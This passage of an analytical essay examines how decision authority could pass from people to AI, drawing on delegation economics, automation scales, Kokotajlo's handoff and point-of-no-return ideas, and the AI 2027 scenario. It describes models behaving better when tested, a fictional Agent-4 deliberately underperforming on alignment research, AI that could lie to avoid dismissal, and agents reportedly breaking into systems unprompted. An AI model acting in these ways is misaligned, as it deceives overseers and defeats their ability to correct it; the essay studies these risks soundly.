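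The overseer has to act on her estimate of $a$, which could be wrong. If she believes $a$ is 0.9 when it is 0.5, she checks as little as in the second row, and the delegate again makes 81% of the decisions. Half of those, about 41% of all decisions, do nothing for her, compared with 23% if she had known the true value. People estimate an AI system's alignment partly from tests, so a model that behaves better when it recognises a test could gain more authority than its alignment justifies.

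This example assumes that the overseer loses nothing from a bad recommendation, which is clearly wrong for the decisions people worry about most. If an unsuitable choice causes her a loss of $L$, she should accept unchecked advice only when $a$ is greater than $(1-a)L$. With $a = 0.9$, she should refuse once the possible loss is more than nine times the gain. So she might let software with this record choose a restaurant for her, but not decide whether to launch missiles. Aghion and Tirole point out that she can also use her formal authority to demand evidence that rules out the harmful projects. But this works only with what they call hard information, which she can verify herself. Otherwise she still has to trust the delegate.

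Overload also shifts real authority. Suppose the overseer in the first row has ten such delegates and her cost of checking depends on her total effort. Her total effort then stays the same, so each delegate gets a tenth of it, and $E$ falls from 0.55 to 0.055. Each delegate's share rises from 22.5% to about 47%, although none of them has improved. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats it as crucial to find out how many AI agents one expert can reliably oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. That number is probably far below the 30,000 agents at work on Anthropic's main internal platform.

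Urgency has a similar effect. The less time a decision allows, the less the overseer investigates, and if she trusts the delegate enough, she won't investigate at all. A delegate whose project doesn't suit her might therefore gain by proposing it late. Aghion and Tirole add that she might learn to treat lateness as a warning sign.

### Does the authority go to the machine or its makers?

Economic theories of delegation assume that the delegate has interests of its own, such as an easier job or a better career. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) keeps their vocabulary but replaces rival interests with misalignment and drift, meaning that the AI may have inherited or developed tendencies that differ from what it was supposed to do. This changes the reason $a$ is below 1 in the model and makes $a$ harder to estimate, but the calculation stays the same. A manager can find out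 whether a new employee understands the purpose of a task by talking to them. With an AI agent, someone has to write that purpose down in advance, in a form the agent can follow and people can later inspect.

*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) raises a more basic objection. It argues that an AI agent pursues whatever objective people configure and has no interest in gaining authority for its own sake, so the power moves to the people who design and configure the agent, whose actions outsiders often don't examine. Suppose an insurer sets its software to reject every claim that lacks a receipt. The insurer chose that rule, so it would be odd to say that the software had taken over when it rejects a customer's claim.

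This describes the insurer well, and probably much of what people call decisions by AI. It fits a large language model less well, because the model may have tendencies that nobody chose. If the insurer told a model to "reject suspicious claims", those tendencies would determine what counted as suspicious in many cases. The insurer could still be responsible for using the model, but knowing what its managers wanted would no longer be enough to predict which customers got paid.

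### Levels of automation

Engineers use a ten-level scale to describe how far a machine has taken over a task. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, proposed the scale. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave the version most people now use. The examples below are familiar or easily imagined uses of software.

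| Level | What the computer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | A teacher marks essays by hand |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | A travel site lists every flight |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Recruitment software shortlists five applicants |
| 4 | Suggests one option | A navigation app proposes a route |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | A coding assistant asks before it runs a command |
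| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes it within a set time | An email assistant sends its reply after ten minutes |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | A bank's fraud system blocks a card and texts the customer |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | A spam filter moves a message to a folder |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | A monitor screens AI agents and passes a few cases to staff |
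| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | A combat drone picks targets and nobody can intervene |

The biggest formal change comes between levels 5 and 6, because level 6 is the first at which the action goes ahead if the person does nothing. From level 7 upward, the levels differ mainly in what the person finds out afterwards, which affects whether anyone will notice a mistake in time to correct it.

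The level is a poor measure of real authority, however. A programmer who approves every command without reading it is formally at level 5 but has about as much control as someone at level 7. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* calls such a checkpoint ceremonial. For approval to give real control, the person has to be able to inspect the evidence, ask for more checks and override the recommendation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that the person needs competence and time. Efforts to help by having the system explain itself or state its confidence have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI.

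Level 3 can also hide a lot of influence. If recruitment software cuts 200 applicants to five, the manager can choose freely among the five, but the software has already rejected 195. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to such systems and concludes that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers still give final approval. This goes beyond the original model, in which an overseer who has learned the right choice always gets her way. A manager who knows exactly what she wants can still miss the applicant who has it, because the software may have already rejected that person.

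Parasuraman and colleagues addressed part of this problem by applying the scale separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. For example, a hospital system might read scans and rank them by urgency with almost no human involvement, but leave each treatment decision to a doctor. Calling the whole system "level 4" would hide how much the doctor depends on the ranking. A patient whose scan is wrongly ranked last may wait days for a doctor to make a treatment decision.

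### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

Automation levels describe who does what while everything works as intended, but they don't cover what would happen if the machine stopped cooperating. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project posted for comment in March 2026, addresses this by separating handing over trust from handing over decisions. People have handed over trust when an AI could do them serious harm if it chose to, and they rely on it not to. They have handed over decisions when the AI decides for itself, or when a person approves in theory but in practice does whatever it recommends.

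He gives small examples from his own programming. When Claude wrote most of his code, he was trusting it not to insert security flaws he wouldn't have noticed, but he still decided how the software should work. Later he began to state only a general goal and accept nearly everything Claude suggested, and so handed over many of those decisions too.

For the large version, he compares people to a child king who leaves the kingdom to a trusted vizier. The king's word is still law, but an outsider who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier's mind and mostly ignore the king's. This gives a practical way to find what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. It also helps show who has gained power when a company uses AI. The people who configured a system still hold the authority if their wishes predict what it will do, but they have lost some if only the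 system's own tendencies predict it.

Either kind of handover could happen without the other. An AI might make every important decision under monitoring so good that it could never seize control, although Kokotajlo finds this hard to imagine. It is easier to imagine an AI that could take over but still follows human orders. The two kinds of handover also call for different advice, which he illustrates with a charity's board choosing a chief executive. One candidate might lie to the board and plot to make himself impossible to dismiss, so the board shouldn't trust him at all. Another would always obey but has different values and is more willing to take risks, so the board could trust her and still not want her to set its direction.

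This shows a limit of the 1997 model, in which the overseer can always reverse a decision. Once people have handed over trust on a large scale, they can reverse the AI's decisions only if it lets them. They might overrule it every day and still have no way of knowing whether they could overrule it on something it was determined to do.

Readers of the draft objected that "trust handoff" was slippery. One pointed out that a company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, yet nobody says the shareholders have handed over trust to them. By the same standard, any economy that relied heavily on AI would count, even with many competing systems watching one another. The reader preferred to ask how much oviersight and what checks and balances there are. Kokotajlo replied that the comparison left him somewhat dissatisfied with his own terms. The objection is strong against the idea that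 people hand over trust on a particular day, but he did not really intend that, since he describes both kinds of handover as matters of degree. The objection is weaker as a reason to drop the underlying question of whether people could stop the AI if it stopped cooperating.

Another reader suggested a third category, "epistemic handoff". Suppose a president makes every decision herself but bases them all on briefings that an AI wrote. In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, the AI gathers and analyses the information, and she makes the final choice. If she reads that the other side is about to cheat on a treaty, the briefing largely determines whether she signs it, though she may believe that she has handed over nothing.

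Presidents have always relied on briefings, so relying on one doesn't always mean losing authority. That depends on whether the president has another source that could show the briefing to be wrong. *Behavioural feasible set* cites work by Dewatripont and Tirole, who found that advocates give selective information but that competition between them limits this. A president could therefore ask two AI systems to argue opposite sides, though two copies of one model would help less because they have the same blind spots.

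### The point of no return

Kokotajlo made a related argument about timing in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020). He argues that for anyone trying to prevent a takeover, the date that matters is when they can no longer change the outcome much. He calls this the point of no return and thinks it could come years before the day people usually imagine as the takeover, when AI is firmly in political control of the world.

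He gives three examples. In one, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, and other developers will release their own before anyone can persuade them of the danger. In another, many limited AI systems have become so profitable that political opposition prevents any attempt to slow down or keep AI out of positions of power. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has damaged public debate so badly that governments can no longer take the risk seriously. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who compares this to climate change, where the effects come long after the last chance to prevent them.

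People still make most of the important decisions in all three examples. The confined AI decides nothing outside its box, and a government misled by propaganda still passes its own laws. The point of no return can therefore come before the transfer of decisions, and someone who only counts the decisions that machines make could miss it.

The point of no return is also hard to define precisely. Kokotajlo defines it by what "we AI risk reducers" can do, but a large government might still be able to act when a small group of researchers could not. In the example about profits, people could in principle change their minds, so the situation is hopeless only if one is confident that they won't. There may also be no single date. If the chance of successfully changing course falls from 90% to 80% one year and to 70% the next, the choice of date is partly a matter of convention. Kokotajlo accepts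 that the loss might be gradual and may even have begun years ago.

He later connects this to the handover of trust. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by his group, AI systems become able to take over around September 2027. Chief executives and politicians go on arguing and giving orders for at least several months afterwards, and the systems obey. *Types of Handoff to AIs* treats this handover as the point of no return. That fits the story because its AI systems are secretly hostile. If they had been aligned, people would have taken the same risk but could still have changed course afterwards.

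### Four tests for a claimed transfer

People who claim that AI has "taken over" some part of life tend to blur these distinctions. Four questions separate them. As an invented example, an AI laboratory announces that an AI now runs its research.

An AI might choose experiments, start training runs, hire staff or release new models, and it could do any of these without the others. How much people need to trust it depends on which of these decisions it makes. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) models delegation by how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its values match the overseer's and which problems it can act on. In this model, an overseer would need near-perfect alignment to be willing to delegate every possible decision. But people might reasonably let an AI choose the next experiment even if they would never put it in charge of everything.

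The stakes of the decisions passed to a machine vary widely. A badly chosen experiment may waste a few thousand dollars, but a dangerous model could harm people far outside the laboratory. Even small decisions can do serious harm when one system makes many of them. If a bank's software wrongly refuses one loan, one family suffers, but if every bank uses the same software, the same mistake could shut a whole group of people out of buying homes.

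**Is the authority formal or real?** Suppose the laboratory's director signs off on every training run and has approved the last 200 without a change. She may have stopped reading the proposals, or the AI may have been right each time. The AI may also have learned which proposals she would reject and stopped making them, in which case she has more influence than her record suggests. Aghion and Tirole warn about this last possibility when they propose counting how often a boss overrules a subordinate. They also suggest looking at whom the decisions benefit and whom people in the organisation try to please. If researchers begin writing their proposals to appeal to the AI rather than the director, they have probably noticed that the AI decides. The laboratory could also test the director by including a few deliberately bad proposals and seeing whether she catches them.

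The answer also affects who should take the blame. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* notes that a person who approves decisions may end up responsible for results they had no meaningful way to control.

**Can people take the decision back?** Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which a delegate acts without asking and the overseer can stop it later, at a cost. They compare this to impeaching a president. If stopping the delegate costs the overseer 5, she will put up with any bad decision that costs her less than 5. If the organisation comes to depend on the delegate and the cost rises to 50, she will put up with much worse decisions, even though her formal right to stop the delegate hasn't changed.

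Taking decisions back from a machine is harder when people have lost the skill to make them. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, states that people cannot stay aware of a system by passively watching it, and that less involvement can erode their ability to step in. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that AI systems may well hand decisions back to people one day, so human institutions should stay in place until then. This is sensible advice, but a decision is not revocable in the sense that matters here if people get it back only when the AI agrees to return it, or if they no longer know how to make it. The laboratory's director may be able to switch the AI off, but she would probably have to switch it back on if nobody left on her staff could choose the next experiment.

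## Why call the transfer of authority the singularity, and what speaks against it?

The authority definition reserves the word "singularity" for the point when the decisions that steer a whole society pass to machines. A laboratory that can no longer choose its own experiments has a serious problem, but few people would call that a singularity. Most of the writers who have worried about a society-wide transfer never called it a singularity either, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that talk of the singularity distracted people from it. Anyone defending the definition therefore has to rely on writers who were mostly arguing about something else. This makes the definition more convincing as a proposal for how to use the word than as a description of existing usage.

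### Machines that act before people understand them

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made an early and detailed case in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He attacked the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Many people inferred from this belief that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. Wiener's counterexample was a checkers program that studied past games, changed how it weighed positions, and after 10 to 20 hours could clearly beat the person who had programmed it.

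Wiener argued that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but that this is little help if they only understand it after it has acted. He did not think the program was cleverer than its programmer in general. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner could stop the machines on any day but goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but the patient cannot stand, because the body gives no information about where its limbs are.

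His condition for effective control can be written as an inequality. People can prevent a disaster only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}},$$

where $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the machine's mistake until nobody can undo the damage. A faster machine makes the right-hand side smaller, and a more complicated one makes $t_{\text{understand}}$ larger. When people say that they could always turn a machine off, they are usually thinking only of $t_{\text{act}}$, the time it takes to reach the switch.

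Wiener also thought that people wanted two incompatible things from machines. A slave-owner wants a slave who is intelligent enough to help and always obeys, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that many Greek philosophers enslaved by less intelligent Romans must have ended up directing their masters. Roman law gave masters about as much formal authority as one person can have over another, but on Wiener's account this did not guarantee them real authority.

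Wiener's *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) argues that people also hand over decisions to avoid responsibility for them. Castaways draw lots to choose which of them the others will eat, and a firing squad gets some blank cartridges so that no soldier knows who fired a fatal shot. A machine serves the same purpose because few people fully understand it and most presume it is objective. If Wiener was right, people may hand a decision to a machine that makes it badly, as long as they can blame the machine.

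### Dependence by small steps

Wiener worried mostly about particular machines that run too fast, while other writers described how a whole society might come to depend on machines. In *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, Sorota recalls Isaac Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict", in which four supercomputers manage the world economy and bring peace and prosperity. The computers seem to make some costly mistakes, but the mistakes are deliberate and hurt a few powerful people who want to undermine the computers. The computers have concluded that the surest way to protect humanity is to keep it from making certain decisions.

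The best-known argument about dependence comes from the 1995 manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with home-made bombs. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted the passage in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000. He had read it in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and found it persuasive before he saw who had written it. Joy condemned the murders but thought that the reasoning still needed an answer.

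Kaczynski expected people to drift into dependence on machines without choosing to hand over power or having it seized. People would let machines make more decisions because the machines' decisions brought better results. Eventually, running society would become too complicated for people to manage, and turning the machines off would amount to suicide.

Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, reached a similar conclusion about far less capable machines. He compared the singularity to an urban legend, with some scientific plausibility and a thrilling punchline. He thought the more urgent danger was that people were "abdicating this control to artificial agents that can't think". Each step makes sense by itself. A GPS device tracks a driver's position better than the driver does, so it would be silly not to use it. If a diagnostic system proves more reliable than any doctor,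 a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit.

Dennett had no objection to this as long as people kept up their own skills and did not overestimate how much the machines understood. He doubted that people would manage either. He feared that machines that are "basically clueless in almost all regards" would hold authority far beyond their competence.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari made the transfer of authority central to *Homo Deus* (2016). He argued that intelligence was separating from consciousness, and that authority would move from people to algorithms that knew them better than they knew themselves. One of his examples is a navigation app. If one of two roads is jammed and the app tells every driver about the clear one, that road jams too, so the app may get better results by telling only half of them. Each driver still thinks she is asking for advice, but the app is now deciding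 who goes where. Harari expected some algorithms to develop from oracles, which answer questions, into agents, which act for their users, and finally into sovereigns.

### Who has called it a singularity?

The political theorist David Runciman applied the word "singularity" most directly to a transfer of decisions. In *The Handover* (2023), he argued that modern states and corporations are already powerful artificial agents. They can make decisions, own property and outlive everyone who works for them. He called their rise the first singularity because it transformed how people live, and treated AI as the possible start of a second.

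*Three AI Futures*, an opinion article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, warns of "a different singularity", in which uncaring machines subjugate people without any need for AGI. It borrows a scale from a book by S. M. Sohn, who expects AI first to assist people in their jobs, then to do the jobs, then to run companies and finally governments. Sohn thinks this will bring abundance. The article argues that it is more likely to leave people facing automated systems that allow no exceptions, and cites customer-service chatbots that keep callers away from human staff. These chatbots are weak evidence that machines are taking over, since a company chose to make its staff hard to reach.

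*Rationality Under AI Mediation*, an essay posted to the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the arrival of superintelligence from a second singularity that it says is already happening, as algorithms increasingly stand between people and the world by screening job applications, ranking news and setting prices. The essay argues that even a perfectly aligned system would do damage in this role, because people could not argue with its decisions or find anyone responsible for them. LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written with heavy help from a language model, so it is hard to know how far the essay represents anyone's considered view.

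Amarda Shehu, a computer scientist in charge of AI at a large public university, has described the transfer from inside her institution. Her *Beyond the AGI Spectacle* is about AGI, and elsewhere she calls the singularity a myth, but her account of how AGI will arrive comes close to the authority definition. She expects people to recognise AGI only in retrospect, when they notice that they have handed over many decisions to systems whose reasoning they can no longer trace, check or override. Her university began with AI tools that helped staff draft memos and students digest their reading. Similar tools then began to confirm appointments instead of proposing them, and to flag which tasks deserved attention.

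Shehu blames a difference in speed, which she calls the absorption gap. AI companies update their models within weeks, but universities take years to revise a curriculum. By the time a university has written a policy for one model, its staff are often using another. The gap resembles Wiener's problem, except that a whole institution is now too slow.

By contrast, Marshall's TIME opinion piece *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* (1 December 2026) describes a future point at which key decisions across global society could pass from humans to machines.

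### The argument in steps

These authors disagree about much, but most would accept something like the first five steps of the following argument. The last two steps make it an argument about the singularity.

1. The course of a society depends heavily on who makes its most consequential decisions. (Empirical, and hardly disputed.)
2. Machines can make such decisions without being conscious and without surpassing people in general. (Empirical.)
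3. People and organisations hand decisions to machines when this brings better, faster or cheaper results, or moves the blame, even if they would reject the overall outcome. (Empirical.)
4. Past some point, people cannot take the decisions back at a cost they could bear. (Empirical.)
5. So people could lose control of their society without an intelligence explosion or a conscious machine. (Follows from steps 1 to 4.)
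6. A singularity is a change after which earlier expectations about human affairs no longer hold, and those expectations assume that people can change course. (Conceptual.)
7. So losing control in this way would be a singularity. (Follows from steps 5 and 6.)

The claim that people delegate even when they would reject the overall outcome needs the most explanation, because it seems to make them foolish. *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture by Dean Ball that OpenAI published with a note that the views are his own, gives a reason why they need not be. Ball imagines a company whose AI systems research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can, even people using AI. If human involvement only slows the company down, its managers have a strong incentive to "take their hands off the wheel". If competition pushes every company the same way, people collectively lose control of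 commerce.

An invented example shows how this transfer can happen even if everyone foresees it. Suppose each of 100 companies can raise its profit by 3 by leaving its main decisions to AI, but doing so makes the economy harder for people to steer, which lowers the profit of all 100 companies by 0.1. Whatever the others do, a company is better off by 2.9 if it delegates. But if all 100 delegate, each gains 3 and loses 10, so all end up worse off even though no manager has made a mistake. An enforceable agreement could prevent this, so the argument shows that restraint is difficult, not that the transfer is inevitable.

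The claim that people eventually cannot take back the authority to make decisions has the least support. Kaczynski asserted it, and Dennett gave only the example of the internet, whose failure he thought could destroy society within days. His example shows how dangerous dependence can be, but the internet doesn't make decisions for the people who depend on it.

Even if every step is sound, the argument shows only that a transfer of authority would be *a* singularity. The authority definition makes the stronger claim that it is *the* singularity. In one possible world, machines become a thousand times better at science within two years, but people still decide how to use the results and can stop the machines whenever they like. In a second, machines never improve much beyond those of 2026, but they run the courts, banks and armies, and nobody can remove them. Only in the second world have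 people lost authority. But the first would probably have new medicines, new weapons and a transformed economy, and it seems stubborn to deny that it had been through a singularity too.

Critics have also attacked the definition more directly. One of their objections refutes the claim that it matches the usual meaning of "singularity". The others do not refute the definition but limit it to high-stakes decisions that people cannot reverse.

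### Hasn't this happened before?

People have delegated decisions for as long as they have had organisations, and to machines for well over a century. A thermostat controls when the heating comes on, an autopilot flies an airliner for most of its journey, and tax offices apply rules that no individual official chose. If these count as transfers of authority, then by this definition the singularity has already happened many times. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener himself compared machines of metal with "machines of flesh and blood", his phrase for bureaus, armies and corporations, and was wary of leaving decisions to either.

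Some of these examples are easy to exclude. A thermostat's decisions matter very little, and although an autopilot's matter a great deal, a trained pilot is there to take over. A finance ministry is much harder to exclude because its decisions affect millions of people and no citizen can switch it off.

A ministry, unlike a machine, depends on people's cooperation. Its officials can resign, strike, leak documents or ignore an absurd instruction, so whoever runs the ministry has to keep enough of them willing to work. If software does all the work, nobody inside has to be persuaded. Delegating to machines could therefore remove a check that delegating to human institutions left in place. That check has stopped coups, although it often fails, as the history of obedient bureaucracies shows.

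Runciman says that one singularity has already happened, which is consistent with defining the singularity as a transfer of authority but makes the definition less tidy. If states and corporations took over many decisions long ago, AI will take those decisions from them rather than directly from people. A citizen would still lose the influence that comes from her government needing her vote, taxes and labour.

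### A slow change without a date

Shehu asks when email software stopped being a tool and became an agent. It first filtered spam, then sorted messages by importance, then suggested replies, and can now handle whole exchanges. No single step seems decisive, so a critic can fairly say that the change is not singular.

But a gradual process can still cross a threshold. Suppose a hospital has 100 radiologists and uses software that reads more of its scans each year. Ten radiologists retire annually, and the hospital doesn't replace them. Without the software, it would need at least 45 to read the urgent scans. It still has 50 after five years, but after six it has 40 and can no longer manage without the software. Nobody notices anything unusual in the sixth year, because the software's share of the work grows as it did before. The hospital could try to hire, but training a radiologist takes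 many years, and if other hospitals have made the same choice there will be few to hire.

The older black hole metaphor can accommodate a transfer of authority. According to general relativity, an astronaut falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special when crossing the horizon, but could not come back. A distant astronomer would not see the crossing. On this reading, "singularity" refers to the impossibility of going back, not to a jolt. The definition then has to exclude gradual transfers that people could still reverse, because those are ordinary automation. Kokotajlo's point of no return is similar, but it can come before any decisions have passed to machines.

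Another difficulty is Shehu's claim that people will recognise the change only in retrospect. If so, it is hard to see what could show at the time that it was not happening. She offers one sign of the change, that people react to a model's failure as they would to an infrastructure failure. This is a good sign of dependence but not of lost authority, because people are also helpless in a power cut, although electricity makes no decisions for them.

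### Is the transfer only an effect?

Many people in AI companies expect the transfer of authority but see it as a consequence of superintelligence. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large laboratory. He did not want people to lose power permanently, but he saw no other outcome once superintelligence existed, and he thought nobody could now stop it from coming. If he is right, the important event is the rise in machine intelligence, and the transfer follows from it.

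Capability is one of several causes of the transfer, so machines can have more or less authority than their abilities justify. In Dennett's examples, people trust machines with more than the machines can do. In the delegation model, the overseer left far fewer decisions to an equally able delegate that she trusted less. Laws, habits and professional rules can also keep people in charge of decisions that machines would make better.

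The transfer of authority could still be the singularity even if it is an effect of something else. A company goes bankrupt because of its debts, but the law treats the bankruptcy as a separate event because that is when the owners lose control. You can't tell exactly when this happens from the debts alone, since two companies with the same debts can fail years apart.

The objection does refute the stronger claim that the singularity has nothing to do with intelligence. If machines far surpassed people at everything, people would find it much harder to check their work or do without them, so most of the pressure to hand over decisions would come from the machines' ability. Forecasting a transfer on that scale would therefore require forecasting capability first.

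### What happens to acceleration and unpredictability?

Nearly every older account of the singularity involves accelerating change, an unpredictable future or both. The authority definition requires neither, because machines could take over decisions while technology advanced at a steady pace, and they could make them predictably.

Asimov's story strengthens this objection to the definition. His four computers have taken over consequential decisions from people, who can't easily reclaim them. But the computers use their power to keep the world stable. In many respects this makes the future more predictable than it was when people were in charge, so Vinge would hardly have recognised it as a singularity.

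A defender can try to tie the transfer of authority back to unpredictability. *Rationality Under AI Mediation* argues that people can no longer predict the decisions that govern their lives, such as whether an employer's software will reject their application. But the essay also says that institutions are getting better at predicting what people will do, so predictive power moves from one group to another. Vinge's prediction horizon, by contrast, applied to everyone equally, including banks and employers.

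Another reply is that ordinary expectations about human affairs assume people can change course. Historians and voters take for granted that people can replace a bad government or abandon a failed policy, even if this takes decades. If that stopped being true, many forecasts would fail even in a calm and stable world. This would be a real discontinuity, and it fits the broad meaning of "singularity". But calling such a future "unpredictable" stretches the term considerably, since someone who knew the machines' goals might forecast it quite well.

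This objection therefore refutes the definition if it is meant to describe how people have used "the singularity". Neither Yudkowsky's three schools nor Sandberg's nine senses include a transfer of decision authority, and most authors who described such a transfer called it something else. The definition can still be proposed as a new use of the word, but its advocates should say openly that they are proposing a change. Otherwise a reader who hears that "the singularity" has begun may think that machines are improving themselves at a runaway pace, when the speaker means only that banks now let software, and not their staff, approve loans.

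### Can't people just switch the machines off?

Marcus replied to talk of lost control that people can still switch AI systems off. This is plainly true of most systems in 2026, so for them the transfer, in the sense that matters here, has not yet happened. It does not show that people will always be able to switch AI systems off.

Wiener's bottle factory shows how a working switch can fail to help, and he did not think safety devices fully solved the problem. A failsafe makes a machine fail harmlessly, as when a pump empties itself instead of bursting, but an engineer can design one only for a danger that somebody has already recognised. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a self-steering car unless it had a handle that let him take over if it headed for a tree. But the handle helps only if the passenger sees the tree in time and still knows how to steer.

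Dependence on AI makes it harder to turn off. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel discusses the US Department of War's decision to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. He thought that Anthropic's customers could still cut its models out of their military work. But he expects AI to eventually be part of how companies build, maintain and operate every product, and then nobody could simply turn it off. For example, if Claude has written the code for a cloud service that the military uses, it is not obvious what removing Claude would involve.

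Patel's example also raises the question of who holds the switch. He thinks a military cannot sensibly let a private company hold a kill switch over technology its operations rely on. If Anthropic could shut down a system but the government could not, the system would still be under human control, but that would reassure only those who trusted Anthropic.

*Three AI Futures* repeats an old joke about the factory of the future, which employs one man and one dog. The man feeds the dog, and the dog keeps the man from touching the equipment. The joke works because the factory runs better without him. An off switch that people have good reason not to use gives them some control, but less each year as the factory comes to rely on the equipment. In *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, an opinion piece in the Indian Express, the corporate adviser Sridharan therefore wants regulators to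 ask practical questions, such as whether anyone can withdraw a system's access and whether a human can actually stop it.

Marcus's point belongs in the definition. People keep decision authority as long as they can switch a system off in time and manage without it. This rules out many cases that people now describe as AI taking over, including most chatbots and nearly all film recommendation software.

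### Does talk of machines hide the companies?

The political objection is that companies and their owners, not machines, take authority from everyone else, and that talk about machines deciding helps to conceal this. In *Whose Singularity?*, Davis (2021) argues that technology always extends human abilities and serves human purposes, and that the pursuit of general AI helps to make the business corporation the highest authority in society. He defines sovereignty as the authority to make the final decision, so he addresses much the same question as proponents of the authority definition but gives a different answer.

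Several journalists and scholars have since made related arguments. James O'Sullivan argued in *Noema* in December 2025 that talk about superintelligent machines draws attention away from the companies and people who already hold power. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, an interview with Hedges, the historian Jill Lepore discusses her book about plans to replace democratic government with automated systems. Hedges says that the people who wield AI seem to worry her more than AI itself. For *The silent coup*, Dunn (2026) interviewed dozens of officials, advisers, technologists and MPs about the British government's use of AI. He found that an act of parliament already contained text from a language model. Dunn explicitly sets aside the question of whether AI will become sentient and asks whether its makers "are helping themselves to your country".

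This is a strong objection to many everyday claims about AI. If a British minister relies on a briefing written by an American model, the company that trained the model may have gained influence over the minister, and a headline saying that machines run Britain would obscure that. Wiener's castaways are relevant here too. An official who wants to avoid blame has good reason to say that the computer decided, and anyone who repeats this uncritically helps him avoid it.

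Davis's broader theory is less convincing. By "singularity" he means Kurzweil's merger of people with machines, and he thinks a desire for immortality drives the development of general AI. His evidence is that Google and some technology investors have also put money into extending life. This shows an interest in living longer, but not that they are building AI for that reason. He also relied on the limits of the technology in 2021, saying that no system could work without human operation or intervention. That was reasonable then, but OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

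If technology serves human purposes by definition, no evidence could show that a system had made a decision its owners did not want. It is better to ask in each case whether the owners' wishes or the system's own tendencies predict what it does.

Authority can also pass first to a company and later to its machines. In the passage Joy quoted, Kaczynski expects that if people kept control of the machines, a small elite would control the large systems while everyone else controlled little more than a car or a personal computer. Ball's argument about competition then applies to the elite. A company that has taken over decisions from a government may find its own managers too slow and hand the decisions on to its AI. Most citizens would notice only the first transfer, because they would already have lost their say in those decisions before the second.

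## How do the best-known scenarios describe the change?

In the most widely read AI scenario of recent years, a small group of executives and officials gains control of a powerful AI, then loses control to it. Other well-known accounts have no such group, no takeover, or no loss of control. It helps to compare them by what speeds up, who makes the decisions at each stage, and whether machines seize authority, receive it from people, or gradually end up with it without anyone deciding that they should. The accounts can also be compared by whether a machine has to become aware of anything.

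### AI 2027 up to the vote

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. They wrote it one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people.

The acceleration is in AI research. In early 2026, a model called Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI. Agent-3 raises this to 4 times in March 2027 and 10 times in June. By September, Agent-4 has raised it to about 50 times, or roughly a year of algorithmic progress every week. Overall AI progress speeds up less, because about half of it comes from extra computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. In June, for example, overall progress is only about five times faster.

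In *AI 2027*, decisions pass to the machines more slowly than research does. At first, each researcher manages a team of AIs. By June 2027, most of the staff can't usefully contribute, although research would still slow by half if they all left. Over the next few months, Agent-3 also begins to advise on how to allocate resources and handle the government. People are sceptical at first, but they defer to it more as it builds a good record on short-term decisions. By September, the AIs' relationship to OpenBrain's staff is like the company's relationship to its board of directors. Boards were one of Aghion and Tirole's examples of formal authority without much real authority.

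By September, OpenBrain also trusts Agent-4 to run much of its daily operation and handle its cybersecurity, so Agent-4 could do the company serious harm. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training rewarded success at difficult tasks and, outside a few narrow fields, could not distinguish honest claims from claims that only looked honest. OpenBrain discovers the misalignment partly by accident. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment research, as if they had been using some of their ability to do it badly.

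Someone leaks the safety team's memo to the press. The government responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which must decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. The evidence is inconclusive, and DeepCent is only two months behind.

### The two endings

In each ending the committee votes 6–4, so two members changing their minds is enough to turn one story into the other.

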